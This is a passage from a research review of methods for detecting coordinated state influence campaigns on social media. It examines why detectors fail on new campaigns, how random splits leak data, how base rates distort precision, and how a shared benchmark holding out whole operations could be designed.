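The effect of language is hard to separate from that of topic. Tian and Rizoiu required most of a campaign's posts to be in English, which should have removed much of the language difference, and BERT's performance still fell almost to chance on unseen actors. However, their summary of the 2018 Internet Research Agency file lists Russian ahead of English, so the training data may have been more mixed than the rule implies. Their summary of a 2019 Chinese file lists Indonesian first and gives #openfollow as a characteristic hashtag, which looks more like follower-trading spam than state propaganda. Twitter's archive contains accounts' whole timelines, so a text classifier may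 be learning from posts that had nothing to do with the operation.

### Tactics

Campaigns also differ in what their accounts do, even when they come from the same country. The three similarity methods that Ariyarathne and colleagues compared with their own had very uneven F1 scores. These are the scores for seven of the 32 campaigns, where flagging every account would give 0.67:

| Campaign | Same reposts | Same hashtags | Synchronised activity |
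|---|---|---|---|
| China_4 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| China_1 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Venezuela_4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Venezuela_2 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Uganda_2 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Uganda_1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Russia_4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |

Comparing accounts' reposts identified almost every account in China_4 but none in China_1, and the method's F1 was zero on nine of the 32 campaigns. A classifier trained on China_4 could learn that shared reposts are the best evidence of membership, and it would then miss China_1. This may be one reason detectors also lose accuracy on later campaigns by an actor whose earlier campaigns they were trained on.

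The best-documented case is the GRU's file of 51 accounts, of which Tian and Rizoiu's ordinary detector found only 42% when it flagged 10% of genuine accounts. Three of the archive files they examined show how different the GRU's methods were:

| File | Accounts | Share of reposts | How accounts posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, 2018 | 3,608 | 38% | 17% of tweets through twitterfeed, which posts automatically from news feeds |
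| China, 2019 | 699 | 19% | 43% of tweets through IFTTT, an automation service |
| GRU | 51 | 14% | 87% of tweets through Twitter's own web client or web app |

The GRU's accounts mostly wrote their own posts. Syria was a frequent subject, and their most-liked English tweet, with 157 likes, was a report from southern Idlib in November 2019. The accounts appear to have been small, hand-run personas posing as commentators or correspondents. In such accounts, a detector finds little of the bulk reposting and automated posting common in the larger archives.

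This explanation is plausible, but Tian and Rizoiu did not test it by changing one habit at a time. Their detector does not use the name of the posting app, so the 87% can matter only indirectly, through the timing of posts made by hand. A low share of reposts alone does not hide an account. The Chinese file has only slightly more reposts than the GRU's, yet the same detector found 93% of the Chinese accounts, although it had already trained on Chinese accounts from that year.

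### Network shape

Network information transfers better than text on average, but similarity networks also differ greatly between campaigns. The first row of this table is calculated from Minici and colleagues' counts of accounts and links, and the second is a measure they call homophily. The last row is IOHunter's score on each country after training on the other five.

| | UAE | Cuba | Russia | Venezuela | Iran | China |
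|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average links per account | 458 | 478 | 31 | 23 | 61 | 36 |
| Links between accounts of the same class | 53% | 37% | 53% | 78% | 81% | 41% |
| Macro-F1 on the unseen country | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Homophily matters because a graph neural network updates each account using the accounts it is linked to. If eight of a campaign account's ten neighbours also belong to the campaign, combining their features with its own strengthens the evidence, but if only four do, it makes the account look more like a genuine user. A network trained where neighbours are usually alike may rely on them too much when applied to a campaign where they are less alike.

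If the figures are plain percentages, 63% of links in the Cuban data join a campaign account to a control, although only 2% of the accounts belong to the campaign. That is possible, given the campaign accounts' longer timelines. But Minici and colleagues also cite a version of the measure that adjusts for class size, and the figures may come from that version.

The number of links varies even more, from an average of 23 in Venezuela to 478 in Cuba. IOHunter receives the link count as input, but an account with 100 links is unusually well connected in Venezuela and poorly connected in the UAE.

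However, neither homophily nor the number of links per account predicts how well IOHunter does on an unseen country. Across the six countries, the rank correlation between homophily and the score is about −0.03. Cuba has the lowest homophily and one of the best scores, while Iran has the highest homophily and the second-worst score. Cuba and Venezuela are at opposite extremes in links per account, and IOHunter did well on both.

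Accuracy may also fall because the most useful kind of evidence differs between campaigns. IOHunter relied mainly on text for the UAE and on the network for China, so weights learned mainly from countries where text is informative could be wrong for China. Six countries are too few to separate these explanations. Rebuilding every network with the same average number of links and repeating the test would at least isolate the effect of density.

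### Time

Tian and Rizoiu tested age more directly by training on one period and testing on a later one. The table compares ordinary training with IO-AI, their method of training against simulated operators:

| Training period | Test period | F1, ordinary training | F1, IO-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | Early 2020 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 2018–early 2020 | Late 2020 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 2018–2020 | 2021 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
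| 2018–2019 | 2021 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

The last two rows have the same test period and differ only in their training data. When 2020 was left out of the training data, the ordinary detector's F1 fell by 0.19 and IO-AI's by 0.07.

Part of the fall may have nothing to do with age. Twitter published four of the 12 training campaigns in 2020, and these supply 44% of the training accounts. Removing them leaves the detector with less data and fewer kinds of operation, and training on fewer campaigns lowers transfer by itself. A fairer test would compare this fall with the fall from removing an equally large and varied set of older campaigns instead.

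Unfamiliar actors are a less likely cause here, because the three campaigns published in 2021 came from Iran and Russia, and the training data contain earlier campaigns from both countries. However, one of the Russian actors, the GRU, was new. Publication dates are only a rough guide to when an operation was active. Twitter published the GRU file in February 2021, but most of the activity in it dates from 2016 to 2020.

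Separate evidence suggests that tactics changed over the years. Gabriel and colleagues measured how quickly accounts followed one another in sharing the same link. Accounts in the Chinese and Iranian campaigns that Twitter published in 2019 rarely did this in quick succession compared with ordinary users. Accounts in the Chinese campaign from 2020 and the Iranian one from 2021 did it about as much as those in the Russian campaign from 2018. A detector trained on the 2019 campaigns would probably not have learned to treat fast link sharing as suspicious, though it was a useful sign in the later Chinese and Iranian campaigns.

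Gabriel and colleagues suggest that the Chinese and Iranian operators copied the Russians, because their early campaigns shared some of the same links. This is a guess, and new contractors or a change in which networks Twitter caught could also produce the same pattern.

### Adaptation and AI-written text

The archived operators could react to Twitter's detectors but not to researchers'. Gabriel and colleagues describe platforms routinely removing networks that share links within a minute of each other, so operators must either share more slowly or risk removal. Some move to other platforms. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that ran from 2014 to 2020, planted fake stories on more than 300 platforms. A later campaign, probably by the same operators, used 35 lightly regulated ones, including Gab and Gettr. Operators can also be slow to abandon a tactic that works, so indicators from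 old campaigns remain somewhat useful.

Language models make one kind of adaptation much cheaper, because software can reword a message for every account. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested the effect on real Telegram posts from June and July 2025. They added simulated campaigns of five to 20 channels to as many as 195 real ones. A language model wrote the campaigns' posts, which pushed invented stories, so the researchers knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign. The table gives AUC:

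| What the detector compared | Easier campaigns | Harder campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00, copied posts | 0.36–0.53, reworded posts |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97, posts within five minutes | 0.42–0.54, posts spread over six hours |
| Similar words | 0.86–0.93, stories with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80, vague stories |
| Similar meaning | 1.00, four campaign posts per channel a day | 0.87–0.94, one a day |

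Rewording made the identical-text detector useless. Comparing meaning instead recovered the busier campaigns, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It failed in practice on quieter campaigns despite good scores, because on average at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

A cut-off low enough to catch 80% of the channels in the hardest quiet campaign would also have flagged about 17% of genuine channels. It would have flagged 30% of genuine channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 27% of those aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli channels. These rates are uncertain because some groups were small, with only eight Israeli channels. The detector was probably flagging outlets that relay the same sources.

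The campaigns were simulations with two weeks of history, so real ones may be easier or harder to detect. The ChatGPT botnet that Ariyarathne and colleagues tested is a partial counterexample. Because its accounts also amplified one another, comparing reposts or posting activity still gave an F1 of 0.99, while comparing hashtags gave 0.34. AI-written text weakens signals based on copied wording, but it does not hide accounts that keep reposting each other.

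The growing use of AI by ordinary people could also make detectors less accurate. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced the genuine Telegram channels with channels run by a language model, the typical channel's similarity score was about 40 times higher than in the real data. The AUC of the detector that compared meaning fell to about 0.6, because the replacement channels looked coordinated too. The simulation exaggerates the effect, since one model wrote for every channel and all of them reacted to the same news. Still, a cut-off set on human writing from 2020 may no longer suit a platform where many genuine users write with AI.

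### Behavioural distance

If behaviour differs between campaigns, it should be possible to predict where a detector will fail. Tian and Rizoiu propose a behavioural distance between two groups of accounts, calculated in three steps:

1. For each group, train a model on its accounts' histories to predict three things about the next post: its emotion, whether it is an original post or a repost, and how long the account will wait before making it.
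2. Give both models the same set of recorded situations.
3. Measure how far their predictions differ, add up the three differences and average over the situations.

For groups *A* and *B* and *N* situations *s*, the distance is

$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s \left[\text{JS}_{\text{emotion}}(s) + \text{JS}_{\text{type}}(s) + W_{\text{timing}}(s)\right]$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If the models give outcome *i* the probabilities *p* and *q*, and *m* is the average of the two, then

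$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of waiting times would have to shift to match the other. It is measured on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so a shift from one minute to ten minutes counts as 1.

Timing can outweigh emotion and type in the distance between two groups. Waiting times run from ten seconds to one day, so timing can add almost 4, while emotion and type can add at most 1 each. If one group waits ten minutes between posts and the other waits one, that adds 1. Reposts make up 38% of the Internet Research Agency's 2018 file and 14% of the GRU's. If two groups reposted at those rates whatever the situation, the difference would add only about 0.06.

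Tian and Rizoiu compared the distance between two groups with how well a detector trained on one worked on the other. Across 18 pairs of training and test groups, greater distance tended to go with worse scores, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 would mean it always did). The 95% interval is roughly −0.1 to −0.8, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the same actors recur in several pairs.

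China mostly fits the expected pattern, in which detectors transfer poorly between distant actors. Its distances from the Internet Research Agency (0.69) and the GRU (0.95) are both above the median of 0.62. Detectors trained on those two actors scored 0.55 and 0.59 respectively on Chinese accounts, but the GRU detector did slightly better despite the greater distance.

Tian and Rizoiu treat the GRU as the important exception. Its distance from the Internet Research Agency is 0.42, the smallest of any group, and a detector trained on the agency scored 0.72 on it, its best result on any other actor. But the detector trained on 12 campaigns missed 58% of the GRU's accounts. The distance does not measure topic or the links between accounts, and it gives little weight to the GRU's low share of reposts, so it could easily fail to reflect what made these accounts hard to find.

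The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a detector can reach a macro-F1 of 0.72 and still miss many accounts. On a test with equal numbers of campaign and control accounts, finding 42% of the campaign accounts while flagging 10% of the controls gives a macro-F1 of about 0.64. The detector also had its highest recall on actors and years it was trained on. A fairer test of the effect of distance would compare recall on several groups that were all new to the detector.

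The measure needs the histories of the accounts in each group, though not labelled controls. An analyst can therefore use it to decide which known campaign to test on next, or to check whether a suspicious group resembles the training data, but not to predict how a detector will do on an operation that nobody has found.

### Remedies

Varied training data help but do not solve the problem. Training on 12 campaigns instead of one clearly improved Tian and Rizoiu's ordinary detector on unseen actors, but its score on those actors' later activity rose only from 0.42 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. Adding variety also requires new labelled campaigns, which Twitter no longer publishes.

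Even a few labelled accounts from the new campaign are useful, especially if the model has already been trained on other campaigns. When IOHunter was trained only on a tiny sample from the target country, its score varied a lot between training runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.074 across the six countries. Minici and colleagues then tried training it on the other five countries first, which raised the score and cut the average standard deviation to 0.025.

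Labelled accounts from a new campaign may help mainly by moving the cut-off. When Gabriel and colleagues tested one of their neural networks on a later Iranian campaign, training it on Russian and Chinese campaigns instead of Iran's earlier one raised its AUC from 0.94 to 0.98 but lowered its F1 from 0.89 to 0.87. The network trained on foreign campaigns ranked the accounts better but had a worse cut-off, which a handful of labelled accounts from the new campaign might be enough to adjust. Someone still has to find those first accounts, so this remedy helps more with expanding an investigation than with starting one.

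Behavioural features don't change when posts are reworded, which makes them attractive now that text is easy to vary. Removing text from Tian and Rizoiu's detector changed its main results by at most 0.02. But behaviour can be as specific to a campaign as vocabulary. Schneider and colleagues found that the Russian accounts on Reddit were most active between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, early morning in the United States. A campaign aimed at Thailand would probably keep different hours. In Tian and Rizoiu's comparison, the random forest that used summaries of behaviour did even worse than BERT on unseen actors.

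IO-AI, which trains against simulated operators that learn to evade detection, gave a larger improvement. It scored 0.81 on unseen actors, compared with 0.62 for ordinary training on the same 12 campaigns. The gain ranged from 0.13 for the Internet Research Agency to 0.24 for the campaign from Ghana and Nigeria, countries with no campaign in the training data. Simulated operators seem to help most where real examples are scarce, but the unseen actors had few accounts, so the individual gains are uncertain.

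The variety and order of the simulated accounts used in training also matter. Detectors trained against only one kind scored 0.64 to 0.67 on unseen actors, little better than ordinary training. Training against all the kinds in random order raised the score to 0.74, and ordering them from easiest to hardest raised it to 0.81. That detector also flagged slightly fewer genuine accounts than the ordinary one (10% against 12%), so the improvement did not come from flagging more accounts.

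Operators also want an audience, which may limit how well they can hide. When Tian and Rizoiu rewarded simulated accounts only for attracting engagement, the accounts became easier to detect, and a fixed detector's score rose from 0.73 to 0.92.

However, the simulated accounts can vary only the emotion, type and timing of their posts, so they cannot move to another platform, build a new kind of network or change how they use personas.

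## Splitting the data and scoring the result

A detector's published score depends on how the researchers divided and counted the accounts, as well as on how well the detector works. Some of the drop in score on new campaigns therefore happens because the within-campaign score was too high. Two detectors with the same score may also perform very differently on a real platform.

### How a random split leaks

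Leakage occurs when the training data contain information about the test accounts that the detector would not have in real use. Suppose ten accounts post from the same script, and a researcher randomly assigns 60% of all accounts to training. If one of the ten lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other nine is in the training set is 1 − 0.4⁹, or more than 99.9%. With only three accounts sharing a script, the chance is still 84%. The classifier can then recognise the test account by the wording it shares with a training account.

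Similarity networks can also leak test data into training. Minici and colleagues built one network per country from all its accounts, and IOHunter processed the whole network at every training step. The test accounts' labels stayed hidden, but their text influenced what the model computed for the training accounts linked to them. A platform looking for the rest of a partly exposed campaign would also have this information, so the procedure suits a within-campaign test, but nobody would have it for a campaign that has not started.

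Holding out whole campaigns does not help if two of them belong to one operation. The four groups that Seckin and colleagues left unmerged are:

- Venezuela_1 and Venezuela_2
- China_1 and China_2
- Russia_1 and Russia_4
- Iran_2, Iran_3 and Iran_4

Merging them would reduce the 26 campaigns to 21. Campaign names can also be unreliable. Venezuela_2 has 33 campaign accounts in the dataset but 501 in the version that Pote and colleagues filtered, so the two Venezuelan names were probably swapped.

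"Leave-one-out" is also ambiguous. It can mean leaving out one account, as Ariyarathne and colleagues did, or a whole country, as Minici and colleagues did.

### Splitting by group, actor and date

| Split | What stays on one side | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing except the individual account | Scripts, shared links, habits and tools |
| By group | Accounts that post near-identical text or share many items | The campaign's topics and working hours |
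| By actor | All of an actor's campaigns and their controls | Tools that several actors use |
| By date | Everything after a cut-off date | The habits of operators who were active before it |

A group split works if the campaign consists of separate clusters, but in a dense similarity network nearly all accounts form one cluster, so there is nothing to split. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting phishing websites, instead leaves out test pages that are too similar to a training page, because many phishing sites come from the same ready-made kit and researchers rarely know which one. Doing this with campaign accounts would remove copied scripts, but also some of the campaign's most typical members.

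Tian and Rizoiu kept each campaign's controls on the same side of the split as the campaign. With the data from Seckin and colleagues, this may still leave one person on both sides, because their separate searches for each campaign's controls could have picked the same person for several campaigns.

Different actors may also share tools. Pote and colleagues found that accounts from ten countries' campaigns had used an app called "erased40502", and suspect that several operators rented access to the same posting service. A detector that uses app names could learn this one from Turkish accounts and use it to recognise Serbian accounts. That would help detect future customers of the service, but not operators who use other tools.

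A researcher who splits the data by date also has to calculate everything else from data before the cut-off. TF-IDF weights calculated from the whole archive, for example, contain information about which hashtags later became popular.

Scoring one detector under several splits gives an estimate of the leakage. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes such a test on 3.6 million records of network traffic. One split assigns records at random, and the other keeps all records from a session in either the training set or the test set. The gap between the two scores estimates how much a classifier gains from training on other records of the same session. A similar comparison for IOHunter would show how much of its drop from 0.96 to 0.79 comes from leakage and how much from real differences between countries.

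### Precision depends on the base rate

Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to a campaign, and a detector finds 73% of them and wrongly flags 10% of genuine accounts, the rates Tian and Rizoiu reported for IO-AI on the GRU's accounts. It catches 73 campaign accounts and flags 9,990 genuine ones, so its precision is 73/10,063, or 0.7%. On a balanced test set of 100 campaign accounts and 100 controls, it catches the same 73 and flags ten controls, so its precision is 88%.

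In general, if *r* is recall, *f* the share of genuine accounts flagged and π the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

| Campaign's share of accounts | Precision | F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 45% | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 7% | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.01 | 0.48 |

Every row shows the same detector, and its AUC would be the same in each. At a base rate of 0.1%, its macro-F1 is below 0.50, the score a detector would get by flagging nobody.

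Real datasets differ this much too. In the versions that Pote and colleagues filtered, the same detector would have a precision of 87% on Egypt_UAE, which has 224 campaign accounts and 242 controls, and 0.6% on Russia_4, which has 20 campaign accounts and 25,550 controls.

For half of the detector's flags among the 100,000 accounts to be correct, it could wrongly flag only 73 genuine accounts, or 0.07%. Measuring a rate that low takes thousands of controls. Silva and colleagues had 113 controls for Iran 3, so a single wrongly flagged control would give a false positive rate of 0.9%.

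### Accounts without a score

Many methods score only accounts that are active enough to compare. Recall cannot exceed coverage, the share of campaign accounts that get a score, because a detector cannot flag an account it never scores. Silva and colleagues scored 124 of the 699 campaign accounts in China 1, so recall on the whole campaign could be at most 18%. Even with perfect precision, F1 could not exceed 0.30.

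The ceiling over all nine campaigns is 50% (4,937 of 9,822 accounts). It falls to 34% without the UAE campaign, which contains more than half of the scored accounts.

The reported AUCs describe only the scored accounts. One way to include the others is to place them all last in the ranking, tied with one another. If *a* is the share of campaign accounts with a score and *b* the share of controls with one, the AUC over all accounts is

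$$\text{AUC}_{\text{all}} = ab\,\text{AUC} + a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)(1-b)$$

The last column applies this formula to the variant with the best mean AUC:

| Campaign | Ceiling on recall | AUC, scored accounts | AUC, all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 85% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Iran 3 | 82% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Venezuela 1 | 82% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| UAE | 77% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Iran 6 | 71% | 0.34 | 0.83 |
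| Iran 1 | 47% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Ecuador | 29% | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| China 1 | 18% | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Iran 4 | 9% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 56% | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The mean AUC hardly changes, but the AUCs of individual campaigns change a lot. Ecuador's falls from 0.93 to 0.64 because most of its campaign accounts have no score. Iran 6's rises from 0.34 to 0.83, although the method ranks its scored accounts worse than chance. That gain comes entirely from the activity filter, which kept 71% of the campaign accounts and 4% of the controls. It is largely a shortcut, because campaign accounts have much longer recorded timelines and so pass the filter more often. A study therefore needs to report coverage for both classes along with either kind of AUC.

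### Averages over campaigns

A mean score can be unrepresentative of almost all the campaigns it covers. The shared-reposts method that Ariyarathne and colleagues tested had a mean F1 of 0.53, but it scored 0.95 or more on four campaigns, between 0.61 and 0.79 on 18, 0.56 on one and zero on nine. Flagging every account would have given a higher mean F1 of 0.67.

The average score also depends on how the campaigns are weighted. Silva and colleagues counted all nine equally, which gave their best variant a mean AUC of 0.75. Weighting by the number of scored campaign accounts would give 0.85, because the UAE campaign would dominate the average. Equal weights suit a platform that wants to know how the method might do on its next campaign, although nine campaigns is a small sample, and two of them may be one operation.

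Averaging across campaigns is more misleading for measures that depend on the base rate. A random ranking of the scored accounts would have an average precision of about 0.86 on the UAE campaign and 0.10 on China 1. Its mean over the nine campaigns would be about 0.45, so a detector with a mean average precision of 0.45 would be no better than random.

### Cut-offs chosen with the answers

Researchers can also raise a score by choosing the cut-off that works best on the test accounts. On a balanced test set, this lets even a useless detector reach an F1 of 0.67 by flagging every account.

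Manchanayaka, Zaidi and colleagues (2024), in *Using Causality to Infer Coordinated Attacks in Social Media*, chose a rival detector's cut-off this way, which favoured the rival. Their own method uses convergent cross mapping, a technique from ecology for testing whether one series of events drives another:

1. Count each account's posts in every hour.
2. Describe each hour by the counts for that hour and the nine before it.
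3. For a pair of accounts, find past moments when the second account's recent activity looked most similar, and use them to predict the first account's activity.
4. Link the pair if the predictions correlate with the real activity above 0.5 and generally improve as more data become available. Flag every account with at least one link.

If one account's posts regularly trigger another's, the second account's posting history should contain traces of the first's. The researchers fixed the cut-off at 0.5 but kept the bin size and other settings that gave the best results.

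One study tested its method on the Internet Research Agency's accounts. The controls were people in the United States who had used the same hashtags. With the 200 most active accounts of each kind, the best version had an F1 of 0.75. With 400 of each, it fell to 0.58, below the 0.67 that flagging every account would score. The researchers attribute the fall to a lack of data on the less active accounts. Even the larger test used only about a ninth of the 3,613 campaign accounts in the archive.

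Tian and Rizoiu set the 10% cut-off in their test on the GRU using a separate set of genuine accounts, so it did not depend on the target's labels. An analyst could do the same before anyone has found the campaign. But the genuine accounts in a new campaign's conversation may behave differently, and the real false alarm rate would then not be 10%.

### Scoring pairs and groups

Some methods return pairs or groups of accounts, and scoring these can give a much better result than scoring individual accounts. In a test with 200 campaign accounts and 200 genuine ones, the basic version of the method from Manchanayaka and colleagues linked 2,404 pairs, and in 96.5% of them both accounts belonged to the campaign. But only 80% of the 165 accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, and this is the figure needed for deciding which accounts to remove. The two figures differ because flagged campaign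 accounts appeared in about 36 pairs each on average, and flagged genuine accounts in about three.

For groups, a common measure is the adjusted Rand score, which compares two ways of dividing the same accounts:

$$\text{score} = \frac{S - E}{M - E}$$

*S* is the number of pairs grouped together in both divisions, *E* is the number expected by chance, and *M* is the average of the two divisions' totals of grouped pairs. Suppose the true teams are {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and a detector returns {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}. The true teams contain 6 pairs, the detector's groups contain 7, and 4 pairs are in both. With 15 possible pairs, *E* is 6 × 7/15 = 2.8 and *M* is 6.5, so the score is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32. Identical divisions score 1, and random ones score about 0.

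The true teams are hard to find because platform labels do not identify them. Manchanayaka and colleagues used the score to compare groups based on topics with groups in their own network, so their best result of 0.38 measures agreement between two algorithms. Treating each campaign as one team would sometimes be wrong too. For example, two Internet Research Agency groups spread the same stories through separate accounts, and a detector that kept them apart would lose points for a division that the operators probably made themselves.

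### Three headline scores

Ding, Han and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media*, report an F1 of 87.3% on Internet Research Agency accounts for their system, ACCD. It works in three stages:

1. It applies convergent cross mapping within clusters of accounts with similar activity, and chooses the settings partly by how precise they were in earlier use.
2. A random forest sorts accounts into four types. People label the accounts it is least sure of, and it treats its own most confident predictions as further labels.
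3. It selects statistical models and cut-offs according to their past results, then uses them to check the suspected pairs.

ACCD's precision is 85.6% and its recall 89.2%, which gives an F1 score of 87.3%. Computing precision requires genuine accounts, but Ding and colleagues describe only the 2,832 campaign accounts in this dataset. Without knowing the share of campaign accounts in the test set, a reader cannot tell how good that F1 score is. Flagging every account would score 67% if half were genuine, and would beat ACCD if more than about 77% were campaign accounts.

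Ding and colleagues also do not explain how they combine five-fold cross-validation with "temporal splitting". If the five folds are consecutive periods and each serves once as the test set, four of the five tests use training data from after the test period. They do not say which accounts supplied the "past results" that guide the settings. If those were the test accounts, their labels influenced the score.

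The paper also reports its results inconsistently. It gives the gain over convergent cross mapping, from 75.8% to 87.3%, as 15.2 percentage points, but the difference is 11.5 points, or 15.2% of the lower score. In a later experiment, it reports an F1 of 91.2% for the full system and lists 87.3% as the system's "validation accuracy".

These differences in test conditions are large enough that ACCD's score cannot be ranked against the best-known figures for IOHunter and the null model:

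| | IOHunter | Null model | ACCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | 96.4 | 0.75 | 87.3% |
| Measure | Macro-F1 | AUC | F1 |
| Campaigns | Six countries, each with its campaigns merged | Nine campaigns, including two that may be one operation | One actor |
| Accounts scored | Those with a link in the similarity network | Those active enough: 50% of campaign accounts, 3.5% of controls | Unclear, because the paper does not describe the controls |
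| Campaign's share of scored accounts | 2% to 38% | 10% to 86% | Not stated |
| Split | Random, within each country | None, because the method does not train | Five folds with an unexplained split by time |
| Use of the target's labels | 60% of accounts for training, 20% for choosing settings | Comparing eight variants | Training, and possibly choosing settings |
| Score with no skill | 0.38 to 0.49, labelling everyone genuine | 0.50 | 67% if half the accounts are genuine, flagging everyone |
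| Worst campaign or country | 0.92 (Russia) | 0.34 (Iran 6) | Only one actor tested |
| Score on an unseen country | 0.79 on average | Not applicable | Not reported |

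## Designing a shared benchmark

A shared benchmark would fix the campaigns, accounts and measures before anyone trains a detector, so that researchers could compare the scores of methods such as IOHunter, the null model and ACCD. According to Mannocci and colleagues, many studies still have no labelled test and validate a method by describing the groups it found.

The closest thing to a benchmark is the collection of 26 labelled Twitter campaigns from Seckin and colleagues. Iannucci and colleagues have used it to compare unsupervised methods. Supervised detectors also need a fixed division into training and test accounts, which the collection lacks, so each team makes its own.

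### Holding out whole operations

An analyst's next case will be a new operation with its own staff and habits, so a benchmark should hold out whole operations for testing. *LOBO*, short for "leave one botnet out" (Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2018), is a precedent from bot research. It gathered about 20 collections of Twitter bots with more than 1.5 million accounts. Its genuine users came from a crawl that started with one real person and moved through the accounts they followed, for up to four steps. With the three largest collections capped at 30,000 bots each, an ordinary classifier using 30 features was 97.8% accurate on held-back accounts.

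They then removed one collection at a time from the training data and tested the classifier on the removed collection. On average it recognised 55% of the unseen bots. To check whether the large collections were distorting the result, they repeated the test with 500 bots from each of 14 collections, and the average was 58%. The classifier found 98% of a botnet that lured people to blacklisted sites, but under 1% of the accounts that retweeted an Italian political candidate.

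A campaign benchmark should copy this procedure, including the cap on large collections. It should also hold out control accounts, which Echeverría and colleagues did not do. They tested each left-out botnet alone, so a classifier that labelled every account a bot would have scored 100%.

They also measured how quickly detection improves with a few labelled examples. With 32 of the Italian candidate's retweeters in the training data, the classifier found 95% of the rest. For bots that researchers had caught with decoy accounts, 256 examples raised the figure only from 80% to 84%. A benchmark should therefore have one score for detectors that get no labels from the new operation and another for those that get, say, ten. The ten should include any accounts used to choose settings or decide when to stop training, because it is unclear how many labelled accounts IOHunter used to get its results.

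### Fourteen tests from 26 campaigns

Seckin and colleagues attribute their 26 campaigns to 16 state actors, which seems to count every country or region in the campaign names. Holding out each actor in turn would give 16 tests, but the names form only 15 groups, because one campaign belongs jointly to Egypt and the UAE and another to Ghana and Nigeria. The campaign shared by Egypt and the UAE should also be held out with the UAE's own, which leaves 14 tests.

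Grouping by country puts Russia's Internet Research Agency and the GRU on the same side of the split, although they are different actors. This is stricter than necessary, but it protects the test when a campaign is attributed to the wrong actor within a country or when a contractor works for several of that country's agencies.

The table shows the accounts left after Pote and colleagues removed those with too little activity. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for a detector's true recall if it finds three-quarters of a group's campaign accounts, rounded to the nearest whole account.

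| Held-out group | Campaigns | Campaign accounts | Controls | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, with Egypt | 2 | 3,573 | 6,880 | 74–76% |
| Russia | 5 | 3,523 | 57,826 | 74–76% |
| Iran | 6 | 3,186 | 26,968 | 73–76% |
| China | 2 | 768 | 54,337 | 72–78% |
| Ecuador | 1 | 620 | 12,858 | 71–78% |
| Venezuela | 2 | 533 | 6,996 | 71–79% |
| Cuba | 1 | 461 | 20,109 | 71–79% |
| Thailand | 1 | 208 | 1,926 | 69–80% |
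| Spain | 1 | 179 | 1,056 | 68–81% |
| Ghana and Nigeria | 1 | 58 | 777 | 63–85% |
| Catalonia | 1 | 35 | 1,856 | 58–86% |
| Armenia | 1 | 26 | 1,104 | 58–89% |
| Qatar | 1 | 24 | 12,960 | 55–88% |
| Bangladesh | 1 | 9 | 543 | 45–94% |

The control totals count a person twice if the searches for two campaigns both found them.

Before pooling, nine of the 26 campaigns have fewer than 50 campaign accounts. The smallest, Russia_3, has four, so each one changes recall by 25 percentage points. A detector that finds three of the four could have a true recall anywhere between 30% and 95%. Pooling by country merges five of the nine into larger groups (three from Russia and one each from Iran and Venezuela), but Catalonia, Armenia, Qatar and Bangladesh still have fewer than 50 accounts each.

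The ten groups with more than 50 campaign accounts can go into the headline average. The other four should be left out of the average but still tested, each with a detector trained on the other 13 groups. For these four, the benchmark can publish the raw counts, such as "18 of 24", and the combined share of campaign accounts found. The four have 94 campaign accounts in total, so finding 70 would give an interval of 65% to 82% for that share. The combined share is a poor guide to performance on any one of the four, but it would show whether a detector does badly on small operations in general. All four remain useful as training data for the other tests.

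Pooling a country's campaigns can also hide failures. Russia_1 supplies 90% of the Russian accounts, so a detector could miss all 40 accounts in Russia_5 and its recall for Russia would fall by only one percentage point. The benchmark should therefore score each campaign with at least 50 accounts separately, average those scores within each country, and report results for smaller campaigns as counts.

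These intervals are too narrow because they treat accounts as independent. If 40 accounts work from four scripts, a detector will tend to find or miss all the accounts that share a script together, so the test has closer to four independent observations than 40.

The number of actors limits a benchmark's precision more than the number of accounts does. IOHunter's scores on six unseen countries average 0.79, but they vary so much that the 95% interval for its average across countries in general is about 0.66 to 0.92. With ten actors and the same spread, the margin would still be about 0.09 either way. Comparing two detectors actor by actor is more sensitive. If they were equally good, one would win on at least nine of the ten actors only about 2% of the time. One would win on at least eight about 11% of the time, so eight wins would be weak evidence that a detector is better.

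Fourteen tests with five training runs each require 70 runs per detector, which is manageable for a random forest but takes a lot of computing time for a large neural network.

### Later periods

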